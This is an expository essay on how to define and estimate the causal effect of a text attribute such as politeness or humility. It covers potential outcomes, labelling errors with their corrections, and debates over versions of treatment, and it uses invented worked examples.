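# Defining the causal effect of a text when its attributes are many and entangled

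## Texts as causes: the question and the basic concepts

A text can change what its readers believe, buy or vote for. Researchers who study such effects treat the text as a cause, like the drug in a medical trial, and call the design *text as treatment*. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) gives some typical questions: whether positive reviews raise sales, whether polite complaints get faster replies, and whether the description of a candidate changes voters' opinions. Each question concerns one attribute of the text, such as its politeness, but that attribute appears alongside a lot of other language.

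Two short arguments for gun control show why that is a problem. *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta et al., 2025) takes them from an experiment on intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to admit that one may be wrong and that the other side may have a point. The arrogant writer wants gun control passed immediately, is certain that guns are "weapons of murder", and says flatly that they don't protect people. The humble writer calls the topic controversial, isn't sure how best to handle it, and thinks some basic legislation "could be a start".

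Suppose a researcher randomly assigns five hundred readers to the arrogant text and another five hundred to the humble one, and the humble text is rated less persuasive. These ratings don't show whether humility makes an argument less persuasive, because the texts differ in other ways. The humble text lacks the vivid phrase about murder, as Tierney and colleagues point out. It also contains no reason for gun control, while the arrogant text contains at least one, and the policy in it is weaker. Any of these differences could have lowered the ratings. Humility might even have raised them, while the missing phrase lowered them by more. More readers would only make the estimate of the gap between these two texts more precise. Random assignment makes the two groups of readers alike, but it doesn't remove the differences between the texts.

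Longer texts can differ in more ways at once. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) ask whether a military background makes voters warmer towards a candidate. They show two real biographies, one of a candidate with military service and one of a candidate without. The candidates also differ in education, marital status and family, and the biographies differ in length and detail.

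Text can also be an outcome or a source of control variables in a causal study. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates all three roles with an online forum. If the forum's owners ask whether a post's writing style changes how many likes it gets, the text is the treatment. If they ask whether a female icon beside the author's name changes the tone of the replies, the text of the replies is the outcome. They may also ask whether the icon changes the number of likes, knowing that users with the female icon tend to write about different topics. The analyst then uses the text of each post to identify its topic and compares posts on the same topic. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) reviews the large literature on this third role, *text as control*. Its methods resemble those for text as treatment, but the icon is outside the text, whereas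 humility is part of the text that the analyst would like to hold constant.

### The concepts, from a drug trial

Statisticians define causal effects through *potential outcomes*. Each patient in a drug trial has two of them: Y(1), the outcome that would follow if the patient took the drug, and Y(0), the outcome that would follow if the patient did not. The effect of the drug on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody ever observes it, because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so most studies aim at the *average treatment effect*,

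E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over some population. An average can hide a lot. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) imagines heart transplants for twenty members of Zeus's family. Ten of them would die with a transplant and ten would die without one, which makes the average effect exactly zero, yet the operation saves six of them and kills another six.

The average treatment effect is an example of an *estimand*, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. *Causal Inference* calls "the causal effect of aspirin" meaningless until somebody specifies the contrast, for example 150 mg by mouth every day for five years against no aspirin. "The effect of politeness" needs the same kind of specification.

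Estimands contain potential outcomes, half of which are missing from any dataset. *Identification* means showing that, under stated assumptions, the estimand equals a quantity the analyst can compute from the data. In an invented example, a hundred patients have a mild form of a disease, a hundred have a severe form, and doctors give the drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | No drug | Of these, recovered |
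|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

The drug looks harmful in the bottom row, where 58% recovered with it and 72% without, because the patients who took it were sicker to begin with. Severity is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Among both mild and severe cases, the recovery rate is 10 points higher with the drug. Half the patients are mild cases and half are severe, so the adjusted rates are (90 + 50)/2 = 70% with the drug and (80 + 40)/2 = 60% without, a gain of 10 points.

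Calling those 10 points the average treatment effect requires three assumptions.

*Unconfoundedness*, also called ignorability, means that among patients of equal severity, whether a patient took the drug is independent of their potential outcomes. It fails if the doctors also based their decisions on an unrecorded factor that affects recovery, such as how frail a patient looked.

*Positivity*, also called overlap, means that every kind of patient had some chance of getting the drug and some chance of going without. The *propensity score* is the chance of getting the drug, given the variables the analyst adjusts for. Here it is 0.2 for mild cases and 0.8 for severe ones. Positivity requires scores strictly between 0 and 1. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, the score for severe cases would be 1, and no adjustment could supply the missing 40% because there would be no untreated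 severe patients.

*Consistency* means that the observed outcome of a patient who took the drug is that patient's Y(1). It can fail when "the treatment" covers several different things. *Causal Inference* gives the example of Zeus, who might survive a transplant by one surgeon but die after a transplant by another, so "Zeus's outcome with a transplant" has no single value. Consistency can also fail when one patient's treatment affects another patient's outcome, as can happen with vaccines.

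Feder and colleagues put the pieces together in a proof of three steps. Write T for the treatment and C for the confounder, here severity:

E[Y(1)] = average over C of E[Y(1) | C]

= average over C of E[Y(1) | C, T = 1]

= average over C of E[Y | C, T = 1].

The top line follows from arithmetic, because an overall average is the weighted average of the group averages. The middle line replaces the average over everyone of a given severity with the average over only those who took the drug, which requires unconfoundedness. Consistency then allows us to replace the potential outcome Y(1) with the recorded outcome Y, and positivity guarantees that there are treated patients at each level of C to average over. The last line contains only observable quantities. With the numbers in the table, it gives the 70%, and the same steps for Y(0) give the 60%.

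Randomising the drug secures unconfoundedness and positivity by design, even for confounders that nobody has thought of. Feder and colleagues stress that it does not secure consistency. This is seldom a concern in a drug trial, since one pill is much like the next. But "a humble argument" can describe endlessly many different texts, and a reader might respond well to one and badly to another. The experiment with the thousand readers properly randomised one humble text and one arrogant text, but it is a problem to interpret the result as the effect of humility.

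### Whole texts as treatments

One way to restore consistency is to treat every exact text as a separate treatment. Let Y(x) be a given reader's response to text x. Because x has no hidden versions, this potential outcome is well defined. The other assumptions still apply: which text a reader gets must be unrelated to how that reader would respond, given what the analyst adjusts for, and each text under comparison must have some chance of reaching each kind of reader. The effect of one text against another, E[Y(x) − Y(x′)], is then as well defined as the effect of a pill, and an experiment that shows two texts to a thousand people can estimate it easily.

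But it isn't useful for most purposes. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, illustrate this with an instructor who wants a catalogue description that will draw more students to her course. The university has records of past descriptions and enrolments, but almost every description occurs exactly once, and most of those she might write have never occurred. For nearly any description, then, she can't compare a group of courses that used it with a similar group that didn't. In the terms of the drug trial, the chance that a given course has a given description is practically zero, so positivity fails almost everywhere.

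Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, say much the same of candidate biographies: each one is unique, so nobody can estimate the effect of a single biography. This is a little too strong for an experiment, where the researcher can show one biography to many people, but it is nearly true in practice. The survey behind Imai and Nakamura's example had 1,246 biographies and 1,886 voters, who each rated up to four biographies on a scale from 0 to 100. Each biography therefore received at most about six ratings on average, far too few to detect a difference between two biographies unless it is huge.

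The instructor needs to know which features of a course description raise enrolment, so that she can build them into her own. Even if more data showed her which description in the catalogue attracts the most students, she couldn't use it, because it describes somebody else's course.

Some people do want the whole-text effect. A campaign with two finished leaflets and money to print one should test the leaflets, and it doesn't need to know why one works better. This aim seems rare among political scientists. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text-based treatments published in two of the discipline's main journals between 2015 and 2019, and found only one about the effect of specific messages. The rest were about the effect of something in the text, such as its tone or an opinion it expressed.

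### Splitting the text: Y(Z, B)

Asking about an attribute means dividing the text into the attribute and everything else. Fong and Grimmer do this with two functions. The *codebook function* g is a rule, applied by human coders or by software, that takes a text and returns Z: 1 if the attribute is present, 0 if it is absent. The other function, h, returns B, the *rest of the text*, which means every other feature that affects the response. The researcher chooses g. Nobody knows h, and the argument needs only that some such function exists. A reader's response to a text x then becomes

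Y(x) = Y(g(x), h(x)) = Y(Z, B).

(The letters vary between authors. Tierney and colleagues write T for the attribute and, confusingly, Z for the rest; Imai and Nakamura write T and U.)

For the gun-control arguments, Z is humility, and B contains the vividness, the reasons offered, the strength of the demand and whatever else moves readers. To find the effect of humility, we need to compare Y(1, b) with Y(0, b), where b is the rest of the humble text. The earlier comparison of the two ratings mistakenly used Y(0, b′) in place of Y(0, b), where b′ is the rest of the arrogant text.

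Writing the response this way assumes that two texts with the same Z and the same B get the same response on average, however much their wording differs. Including more in B can make this assumption safer, but it leaves fewer pairs of texts that share the same B and differ in Z.

Fong and Grimmer define the average effect of the attribute by taking the difference at each value of B and averaging:

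sum over b of { E[Y(1, b)] − E[Y(0, b)] } × Pr(B = b).

A researcher has to make three choices before this formula has a definite meaning, and most disagreements about the effect of a text involve at least one of them.

To define what varies, researchers have to decide what counts as humility. Tierney and colleagues taught their participants that it involves respect for other people's beliefs, attention to counterarguments and admission of one's own limits. A codebook that included only phrases like "I'm not sure" would produce a different Z, and quite possibly a different effect, even though both versions would be called humility.

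The researcher chooses what stays fixed by drawing the line between Z and B, and that line can move even within a single study. Tierney and colleagues define humility to include respect for others' beliefs, but when they test statistical methods on their data, they use the respectfulness of a text as the confounder that the methods have to adjust for. Both uses make sense, but "the effect of humility" includes the effect of respect under their definition and not in their test. A researcher may also hold nothing fixed and let the rest of the text differ as it usually does. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) call the result a natural effect, as opposed to an isolated one.

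The weights Pr(B = b) have to come from some collection of texts, and the average effect can depend heavily on which one. Suppose humility lowers an argument's persuasiveness by 10 points when the language is vivid and has no effect when it is plain. The average effect is then −8 in a collection where 80% of the arguments are vivid and −2 in one where 20% are, and both figures are correct. Lin and colleagues therefore make the choice part of the definition by requiring the analyst to name a target distribution, such as the whole collection or only those texts in it that have the attribute.

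A reward model, usually built from a language model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models and to choose among their outputs. The gun-control problem arises again when we ask whether a reward model rewards positive sentiment. Reber, Richardson and colleagues point out in *RATE* (2024) that if the negative responses in a dataset also have more typos, the average rewards of positive and negative responses can differ widely even when the reward model is insensitive to sentiment.

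## The attribute as intended, as written and as perceived

The codebook function g depends only on the words of a text, so a complaint has the same value of Z no matter who writes or reads it. Fong and Grimmer point out that coders who work without guidelines still apply such a rule, though it is unwritten.

### Changing the rule changes the treatment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether banks answer polite complaints faster. One rule calls a complaint polite if it contains "please" or "thank you". Another asks trained coders whether the writer is considerate towards the recipient. "Thank you for nothing, and please learn to read" is polite under the word list and rude to the coders. "I know you must be busy, and I'd be grateful for any help" is the reverse. In an invented dataset, a hundred complaints fall into each of four groups, which are alike in every other way:

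| Tone | "Please" or "thank you" | Reply within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Considerate | Yes | 70% |
| Considerate | No | 66% |
| Hostile | Yes | 40% |
| Hostile | No | 44% |

Under the word list, polite and impolite complaints both get a timely reply 55% of the time, so politeness has no effect. Under the coders' rule, the rates are 68% for polite complaints and 42% for impolite ones, an effect of 26 points. Both results are correct, because the two rules define different treatments.

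Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, found a similar pattern in real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards them to the companies concerned. They scored each complaint with politeness software, called the top quarter polite and the bottom quarter impolite, and dropped the rest. Adjusting only for the product and company, they estimated that politeness raised the chance of a reply within 15 days by 4.0 percentage points. They then trained a classifier on these labels and moved any "impolite" complaint that it classified as polite into the polite group. The estimate rose to 9.6 points, although the outcomes and the adjustment had not changed. The second figure is the effect of a different treatment if the software's score defines politeness, but it may be a better estimate of the same effect if the score is only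 a way of detecting politeness.

### Who means what by politeness

"Politeness" can refer to what the writer intended, what the text contains under the coding rule, or what the reader perceives. A customer who writes "I look forward to your prompt response" may intend courtesy, but the sentence contains nothing on the list of polite words. One clerk reads it as courteous and another as a threat. Perceived politeness can therefore differ between readers of the same text, although its coded value stays the same.

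Pryzant and colleagues start from the writer's intent. They imagine telling writers to be polite, or not to be, and define the effect as the resulting difference in outcomes. This definition is attractive because someone could actually give such an instruction. But the reader produces the outcome, so Pryzant and colleagues also define the effect of changing what the reader perceives. They prove that the two effects are equal and identified under three assumptions. The text must contain everything that confounds perception and outcome, positivity must hold for the rest of the text, and readers must perceive exactly what writers intended. Researchers usually observe neither intent nor perception, so a classifier's label serves as a *proxy*, a noisy measurement of the real treatment.

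The assumption that intent and perception agree is plausible in their experiments with Amazon reviews, where the writer's star rating shows whether the review is positive, but complaints have no such rating for politeness. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, make the same assumption, and their opening example is a polite or rude email. The assumption is harder to accept for emails, because people often misjudge their tone.

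Fong and Grimmer define the attribute from the text alone because intent can affect the outcome only through the words. If some clerks skip the courteous opening or take it as sarcasm, the coding stays the same, and the effect is an average over clerks who perceived the courtesy and those who didn't. This average is useful to letter writers because they control the words but not the clerk's attention.

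Advice such as "write politely" is aimed at writers' intentions, so its effect should arguably include the attempts that fail. But the assumption that readers always perceive what writers intended rules out those failures too. Advice to write politely may also make people write longer letters. Neubrander and colleagues therefore separate the effect of assigning a label to a document, which can change its other attributes, from the effect of the perceived attribute alone.

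They then assume that the label matches the reader's perception. They defend this assumption for treatments defined by a word list, because readers can be expected to recognise the words. I would limit that defence to the words themselves, because a clerk who reads "thank you for nothing" sees the "thank you" but doesn't perceive politeness.

### Estimating the effect of a perceived attribute

Some questions are about perception itself, such as whether clerks reply sooner to customers they perceive as polite. Assigning complaints to clerks at random doesn't answer this question, because a cheerful clerk may both perceive more politeness and reply sooner. Comparing clerks who perceived politeness with those who didn't would then mix the effect of perception with that of cheerfulness.

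Imai and Nakamura use the coded attribute as an *instrument* for the perceived one. An instrument shifts the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and is unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome. In a drug trial where some patients skip their pills, the coin toss that assigned the pills is an instrument for taking them. Here the coded politeness of the complaint corresponds to the coin toss, and it has to meet four conditions.

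*Independence* requires assigning texts to clerks at random and adjusting for the rest of the text, since polite complaints may also be longer or clearer. *Relevance* means that coded politeness leads at least some clerks to perceive politeness. *Monotonicity* means that coded politeness never makes a clerk less likely to perceive politeness. The *exclusion restriction* means that, with the rest of the text held constant, coded politeness affects the reply only through the clerk's perception of politeness.

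The effect of perceived politeness is then a ratio:

(difference in outcome between coded-polite and coded-impolite texts) ÷ (difference in the share of readers who perceive politeness).

Suppose that, after adjustment, 60% of complaints coded as polite and 54% of those coded as impolite get a timely reply, and that clerks perceive politeness in 80% of the first group and 30% of the second. Dividing the 6-point difference in replies by the 50-point difference in perception gives an estimated effect of 12 percentage points. By the exclusion restriction, clerks who would perceive politeness in both versions of a complaint, or in neither, reply to both versions at the same rate. The 6-point difference must therefore come entirely from the 50% of clerks who perceive politeness only when the text contains it, so the estimate is the rise in their reply rate and applies only to them.

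Imai and Nakamura consider monotonicity reasonable for a candidate's military background, because readers should not notice a background that the biography never mentions. The assumption is less safe for politeness, since a clerk can take elaborate courtesy as mockery. Imai and Nakamura also concede that the exclusion restriction may fail, because an attribute can influence people who don't notice it. If courtesy adds 2 points without anyone noticing it, only 4 of the 6 points come from perceived politeness, and the true effect is 8 points instead of 12. Recording perception as yes or no adds to the difficulty, because a clerk who answers "not polite" to both versions may still find one of them less rude and reply to it sooner.

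Researchers also have to measure perception, usually by asking the clerk how polite the text seemed. Asking before the clerk replies draws attention to politeness and may change the reply, which is known as priming. Researchers can ask afterwards instead, but the clerk's decision may then influence the answer.

### What wrong labels do to the estimate

A researcher who defines politeness by a word list and applies the list to every text makes no labelling errors. If politeness is instead defined as what trained coders judge to be polite, paying them to label a million complaints is too expensive, so researchers often use a language model. Its labels will sometimes differ from the ones the coders would have given.

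Suppose that truly polite complaints get a timely reply 60% of the time and impolite ones 50%, and that nothing else about the texts causes confounding. The *positive predictive value*, PPV, is the share of "polite" labels that are right, here 0.9. The *negative predictive value*, NPV, is the share of "impolite" labels that are right, here 0.8. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, each labelled group is a simple mixture:

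labelled polite: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59%

labelled impolite: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52%

The 10-point effect appears as 7 points. In general,

apparent effect = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true effect.

Pryzant and colleagues derive the same factor for each level of the rest of the text and call the resulting bias benign, since it shrinks the effect without changing its sign. The sign is guaranteed to stay the same only if the labels are more accurate than chance and the effect has the same sign in every kind of text. Suppose politeness adds 10 points for mortgage complaints and subtracts 8 for bank account complaints, with equal numbers of each. The true average effect is +1, but if the factor is 0.5 for mortgages and 0.9 for bank accounts, the apparent average is (5 − 7.2)/2 = −1.1.

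A bigger problem arises when the errors are related to the outcome. The next table keeps the PPV at 0.9, the NPV at 0.8, the two labelled groups equal in size and the true effect at 10 points. It varies only the reply rate of the polite complaints that the model missed, and adjusts the rate for those it identified so that polite complaints still average 60%.

| Polite, caught | Polite, missed | Labelled polite | Labelled impolite | Apparent effect |
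|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 59.0% | 52.0% | 7.0 |
| 58% | 69% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 3.4 |
| 56% | 78% | 55.4% | 55.6% | −0.2 |
| 62% | 51% | 60.8% | 50.2% | 10.6 |

The labels are 85% accurate in every row, so accuracy alone can't tell a researcher how large the bias is, or even its direction.

In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) found errors of this kind in the labels for 35,618 LinkedIn job postings. A language model had labelled each job as remote or not, to help estimate how much more remote jobs pay. Almost every posting it flagged was remote, so the usual check, reading a sample of the flagged texts, would not have revealed the problem. But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs. It missed long postings that mentioned remote work once, further down, while catching short ones that mentioned it near the top. Long postings tend to advertise better-paid jobs, and among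 otherwise comparable remote jobs, the missed ones paid about 8% more than the caught ones. The errors reduced the estimated pay gap from 15% to about 9%. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, two thirds of the bias disappeared. Collecting more postings would have narrowed the confidence interval without removing the bias.

In this case another feature of the text, its length, links the errors to the outcome. Comparing texts of similar length can help if the errors are unrelated to the outcome among those texts. Pryzant and colleagues prove that without any adjustment for the text, even a highly accurate label can produce a badly misleading estimate. They illustrate this with real reviews and simulated clicks on the products. The true effect of a positive review was −15.0 points, but an estimate that used a word list and adjusted only for the type of product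 was +6.3. Their estimator TextCause, which also adjusts for the text, gave +0.5. This nearly removed the spurious positive effect but didn't recover the large negative one.

### Correcting the labels with a hand-coded sample

Dividing the apparent effect by PPV + NPV − 1 works only when the errors are unrelated to the outcome. In the second row of the table, it would raise the apparent effect from 3.4 to 4.9, still less than half the true effect. A better correction uses the outcomes of the mislabelled texts.

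*Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, does this with a random sample of texts that experts label by hand. Take 20,000 complaints that match the second row. The model labels 10,000 polite, of which 5,720 got a timely reply, and 10,000 impolite, of which 5,380 did. Experts then code a random tenth. In a typical sample they find 200 polite complaints that the model missed, 138 of them with a timely reply, and 100 impolite complaints that it called polite, 50 of them with a timely reply. Each hand-coded complaint stands for ten, so the corrected totals are:

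polite complaints: 10,000 + 10 × (200 − 100) = 11,000

polite complaints with a timely reply: 5,720 + 10 × (138 − 50) = 6,600

After correction, 60% of polite complaints receive timely replies. The same corrections leave 9,000 impolite complaints, of which 4,500, or 50%, receive timely replies, so the 10-point effect reappears.

The 2023 method was for labels that serve as the outcome of a regression. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, write it out for a label that serves as the explanatory variable, as politeness does here. Each text makes a contribution m to the equations that determine the regression estimate, and the method replaces it with

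m(predicted label) + (R/π) × [m(hand label) − m(predicted label)],

where R is 1 for hand-coded texts and 0 for others, and π is the probability of choosing the text for hand-coding. Since R/π averages 1, the terms with the predicted label cancel on average and the correct contribution remains. The method needs no assumption about the model's errors. It does need accurate hand labels, a known π, and some chance of selection for every text.

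Correcting a model's labels with even a few hand labels can improve estimates substantially. Egami, Hinck and colleagues estimated how common misinformation was in a set of 500 texts, using a language model that was right 78% of the time. With its uncorrected labels, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 hand labels, the corrected intervals contained it 96% of the time. *Efficient Estimation of Causal Effects Under Two-Phase Sampling* (2025) reports similar results from simulations with errors in both the treatment and the outcome. The uncorrected estimate was severely biased throughout, while the main corrected estimators had roughly accurate intervals except in the smallest samples.

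Farahat warns that when an attribute is rare, a simple random sample contains very few of the texts that the model missed, so coders should deliberately sample unflagged texts, most heavily where misses are likely. He also advises coders to label texts without seeing the outcome. In his study, a reader's "remote" labels tracked pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible as when it was hidden, though Farahat calls this difference suggestive, not conclusive.

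Hand-coding also requires choosing again between intent, content and perception, because the correction moves the estimate towards whatever the hand labels record. Coders who read complaints can record the content as their guidelines define it, but not the writer's intent or a particular clerk's perception. Farahat had a similar problem when he first treated the employer's own "remote" field as the truth. Of the postings that the model seemed to have flagged wrongly, 86% were remote according to their text.

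If reliable hand labels are unavailable, Egami and Shin suggest combining labels from three or more imperfect labellers. The analyst can then use the pattern of agreement to estimate how often each labeller errs, provided that their errors are independent given the true label, the outcome and measured features of the text. Different language models may well break this condition. If they all mistake sarcastic thanks for politeness, and the measured features don't capture sarcasm, their agreement will make them look more accurate than they are.

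A researcher can also calculate how bad the errors would have to be to overturn a result. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by deployed language models, does this for labels from a language-model judge, after repeating the analysis with a second judge. In the first row of the table, if 10% of the complaints labelled polite are really impolite and, in the worst case, all of those got a timely reply, the truly polite complaints in that group have a rate of (59 − 10)/0.9 = 54%, still above the 52% for complaints labelled impolite. But if 20% of the complaints labelled impolite are really polite and none of those got a timely reply, the truly impolite ones have a rate of 52/0.8 = 65%, and the sign of the effect reverses.

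## Whether one attribute can change while the rest stays the same

Suppose a bank's researchers agree on what counts as a polite complaint and label every complaint correctly. They still can't say what would happen if customers wrote more politely, because customers can do that in several ways. "You charged my card twice. Refund the second payment" becomes polite if the customer adds "please", ends by thanking the clerk, or turns the demand into a question, such as "Would you mind checking whether I might be due a refund?" The question is also easier to put off. Say that the original complaint gets a timely reply 50% of the time, and that the polite ones have these invented rates:

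| Rewrite | Timely reply | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Please" added | 52% | +2 |
| Thanks added | 58% | +8 |
| Demand turned into a question | 44% | −6 |

If 60% of polite customers add "please", 30% add thanks and 10% ask a question, politeness raises the reply rate by 3 points on average. If the shares are instead 20%, 20% and 60%, politeness lowers the rate by 1.6 points.

Statisticians call the three rewrites *versions* of one treatment, and these versions cause the same trouble as Zeus's two surgeons. The choice of polite phrase affects the response, so it belongs in B in the notation Y(Z, B). But nobody can hold that choice fixed while changing Z, because an impolite complaint contains no polite phrase. Fong and Grimmer offer two options for a feature that can occur only when the attribute is present: measure the feature and adjust for it, or count it as part of the attribute and average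 over it. Averaging seems natural here, but whether such an average is meaningful is controversial.

### Vague interventions and vague effects

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made the case for doubt in *Does Water Kill?* (2016), and Lundberg (2019) retraces it in the teaching slides *Versions of Treatment*. During London's cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow worked out that water was killing people. But "does drinking water kill?" has no definite answer. The question becomes more definite if we narrow it to fresh water, then to a swig of it, then to a swig from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September. We also have to name the alternative, such as drinking only from other pumps, and say whether the victims get rehydration treatment. Hernán advises adding details "until no meaningful vagueness remains".

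His other example is body weight. Two people can reach the same weight, one by smoking and the other by moderate exercise, and their risks of death will differ. "The effect of weight on mortality" is therefore vague unless we specify how weight changes. Many researchers turn this into a rule about which variables to study. As *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* states it, a variable is suitable for studying its effect on an outcome only if we have well-defined interventions on it. Politeness would not qualify, because "make it more polite" can mean +8 or −6.

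VanderWeele (2018), in the appendix to *On Well-Defined Hypothetical Interventions in the Potential Outcomes Framework*, gives a criterion for how much detail is enough when specifying a hypothetical change. The change is well defined if the changed state, together with the rest of the world and the laws of nature, fixes a single outcome for each individual, or a single probability distribution of outcomes. Details that make no difference to the outcome can be left unspecified. The detail required therefore depends on which outcome we study, and a coarser outcome requires less. For example, the choice between two polite phrases might change the hour at which a clerk replies without changing whether the reply comes within 15 days.

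VanderWeele treats ambiguity as a matter of degree and compares two cases. We can easily imagine one genetic variant being different and everything else the same, even if no technology can alter it. But a town can't be ten degrees warmer without differences in wind, air pressure and the weather in neighbouring towns, and many combinations of these would produce the same temperature. Changing one word of a text resembles changing the genetic variant, while changing its politeness can be more like changing the temperature.

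Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, rejects the premise. He replied on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015) that consistency is a theorem about counterfactuals, so analysts don't need to assume it. In his view, practical ways of changing someone's weight have side effects that analysts must account for during estimation, but the effect of weight itself can be defined without them. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* extends the argument by counting a variable as a cause if other variables respond to it, whether or not anyone can manipulate it. Lundberg illustrates this position by adding smoking and exercise to the diagram as confounders of weight and death. On this view, any remaining vagueness shows only that the diagram is incomplete.

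But the analyst still has to complete the diagram. A single arrow from politeness to replies is not enough if "please" increases replies and a timid question reduces them. The analyst needs a separate variable for the phrase used, and adding it means specifying the versions of politeness, as Hernán wanted. VanderWeele likewise accepts Pearl's operation of setting a variable to a value only where the value is specific enough to fix the distribution of the outcome. The dispute matters less for texts than for body weight because both sides can agree that a reader's response to one exact text is well defined, though how to average over texts remains open.

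### What a study estimates when versions differ

VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal Inference under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, explained what the ordinary estimate means when researchers ignore differences between versions of a treatment. One result covers treatments that researchers define by grouping finer ones, such as "exercises at least 30 minutes a day". Coded texts fit this case because the customer writes an exact text x, which the codebook then classifies as polite (Z = 1) or impolite (Z = 0).

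Let L be what the analyst adjusts for, such as the product and the company. Assume that among complaints with the same L, which text was written carries no information about the potential outcomes Y(x). Then, for each value l,

E[Y | Z = 1, l] = sum over x of E[Y | x, l] × Pr(x | Z = 1, l)

= sum over x of E[Y(x) | l] × Pr(x | Z = 1, l).

The top line splits the average for polite complaints into averages for each exact text. The bottom line follows from unconfoundedness and from consistency, which is safe to assume for exact texts. The same steps work for Z = 0, and averaging the difference between the two results over L gives the usual adjusted estimate.

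That estimate therefore equals the result of an imaginary trial. For each kind of complaint, one group of clerks gets texts drawn at random from the polite complaints of that kind, and another group gets texts drawn at random from the impolite ones. The researcher doesn't need to know which version each customer used. The average is meaningful as long as the researcher specifies which distribution the versions come from.

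VanderWeele and Hernán apply the result to loneliness and depression among 229 older adults. After adjusting for earlier symptoms and other covariates, they find that people who scored above 35 on a loneliness scale from 20 to 80 later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms. They concede that nobody could run the corresponding trial. Nobody knows exactly which conditions make up "loneliness above 35", so it is hard to tell whether the adjustment covered everything that influences both those conditions and depression. A text study has an advantage here because the underlying treatment is the text, which the researcher has on file.

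But the imaginary trial draws whole texts, so the estimate includes the effects of anything else that differs between polite and impolite complaints, such as length. The theorem gives the estimate a definite meaning, but the estimate may not measure the effect of politeness alone.

In other studies the treatment is assigned first and the version second, as when a hospital assigns a patient to surgery and then to a surgeon. Telling customers to be polite and letting them choose the words follows this order. The estimate is the effect of the instruction as those customers would carry it out. VanderWeele and Hernán call this the effect of a *policy*, whereas a *regime* specifies both the treatment and the version. In observational data, the analyst must also adjust for anything that influences both the treatment and the version. For example, a customer's experience with complaints might influence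 both whether she is polite and which phrase she picks, and it would then distort the comparison even if it affected the reply only through the wording. Randomising the instruction removes this problem.

Researchers can also choose a distribution of versions that nobody has tried. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss two ways of making everyone exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. In both, people who already do so carry on as before. The others either exercise for exactly 30 minutes or are assigned an amount drawn at random from the amounts that similar active people do. For complaints, researchers could similarly add a bare "please" to every impolite one, or draw a polite phrasing at random from those that customers use in similar complaints. With the invented figures and the first mix of versions, adding "please" raises the reply rate of the changed complaints by 2 points, and the random draw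 raises it by 3.

An average over versions can still mislead someone who will use a different mix. VanderWeele and Hernán warn that "treatment is better than control" is always relative to how people currently choose versions, and some version of the control may beat every version of the treatment. The bank must study the versions separately before it can advise customers to add thanks, which gains 8 points, instead of advising them to be polite, which gains 3.

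### Correlation, habit and meaning

Averaging over versions settles how the attribute changes, but not whether the rest of the text can stay the same. That depends on why two attributes occur together.

Sometimes two attributes merely happen to occur together in a collection of texts. The humble argument for gun control in the first section was also the less vivid one, but a writer can be both humble and vivid: "I may be wrong, but a loaded gun in a kitchen drawer looks to me like a funeral waiting for a date." Another can be arrogant and dull: "The legislature must adopt the measure. No serious person disagrees." Humility can therefore change while vividness stays fixed, or the reverse, so the effect of each is clearly defined. The correlation still makes these effects harder to estimate, because the collection may contain few texts that are humble and vivid or arrogant and dull.

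In other cases, a cause or a habit links the attributes. People who expect things to go well tend to write in cheerful words, so optimism usually brings positive emotion with it. But a text can have one without the other. "The scan was clear, and I expect to be back at work in March" is optimistic but has no emotional words, while "I'm so happy to be home, though I know the cancer will return" expresses positive emotion but is pessimistic. Researchers can therefore measure two different effects. If they tell writers to be more optimistic and let the emotional language follow, they get the effect of optimism together with what it brings about. If they edit the predictions and leave the emotional words alone, they get the effect of optimism with emotion held fixed. Adjusting for emotional language when estimating the effect of the instruction removes part of that effect, an error statisticians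 call *post-treatment bias*. Editing has its own risk, because readers may find the combination of optimism and grim language odd and react to that.

Attributes can also go together because of what they mean or how they are composed, as informativeness and length do. Imagine a 100-word answer that states five facts in 12 words each and has 40 words of filler. Adding two facts of the same size makes it 124 words long. An editor can bring it back to 100 words by cutting the filler to 16 words, or by keeping the filler and shortening each fact to eight or nine words, which makes the prose denser. No edit can add facts and keep the length, filler and density all the same, because the length is the filler plus the words used to state the facts. "The effect of informativeness with length held fixed" therefore needs a further clause specifying how the filler or density changes.

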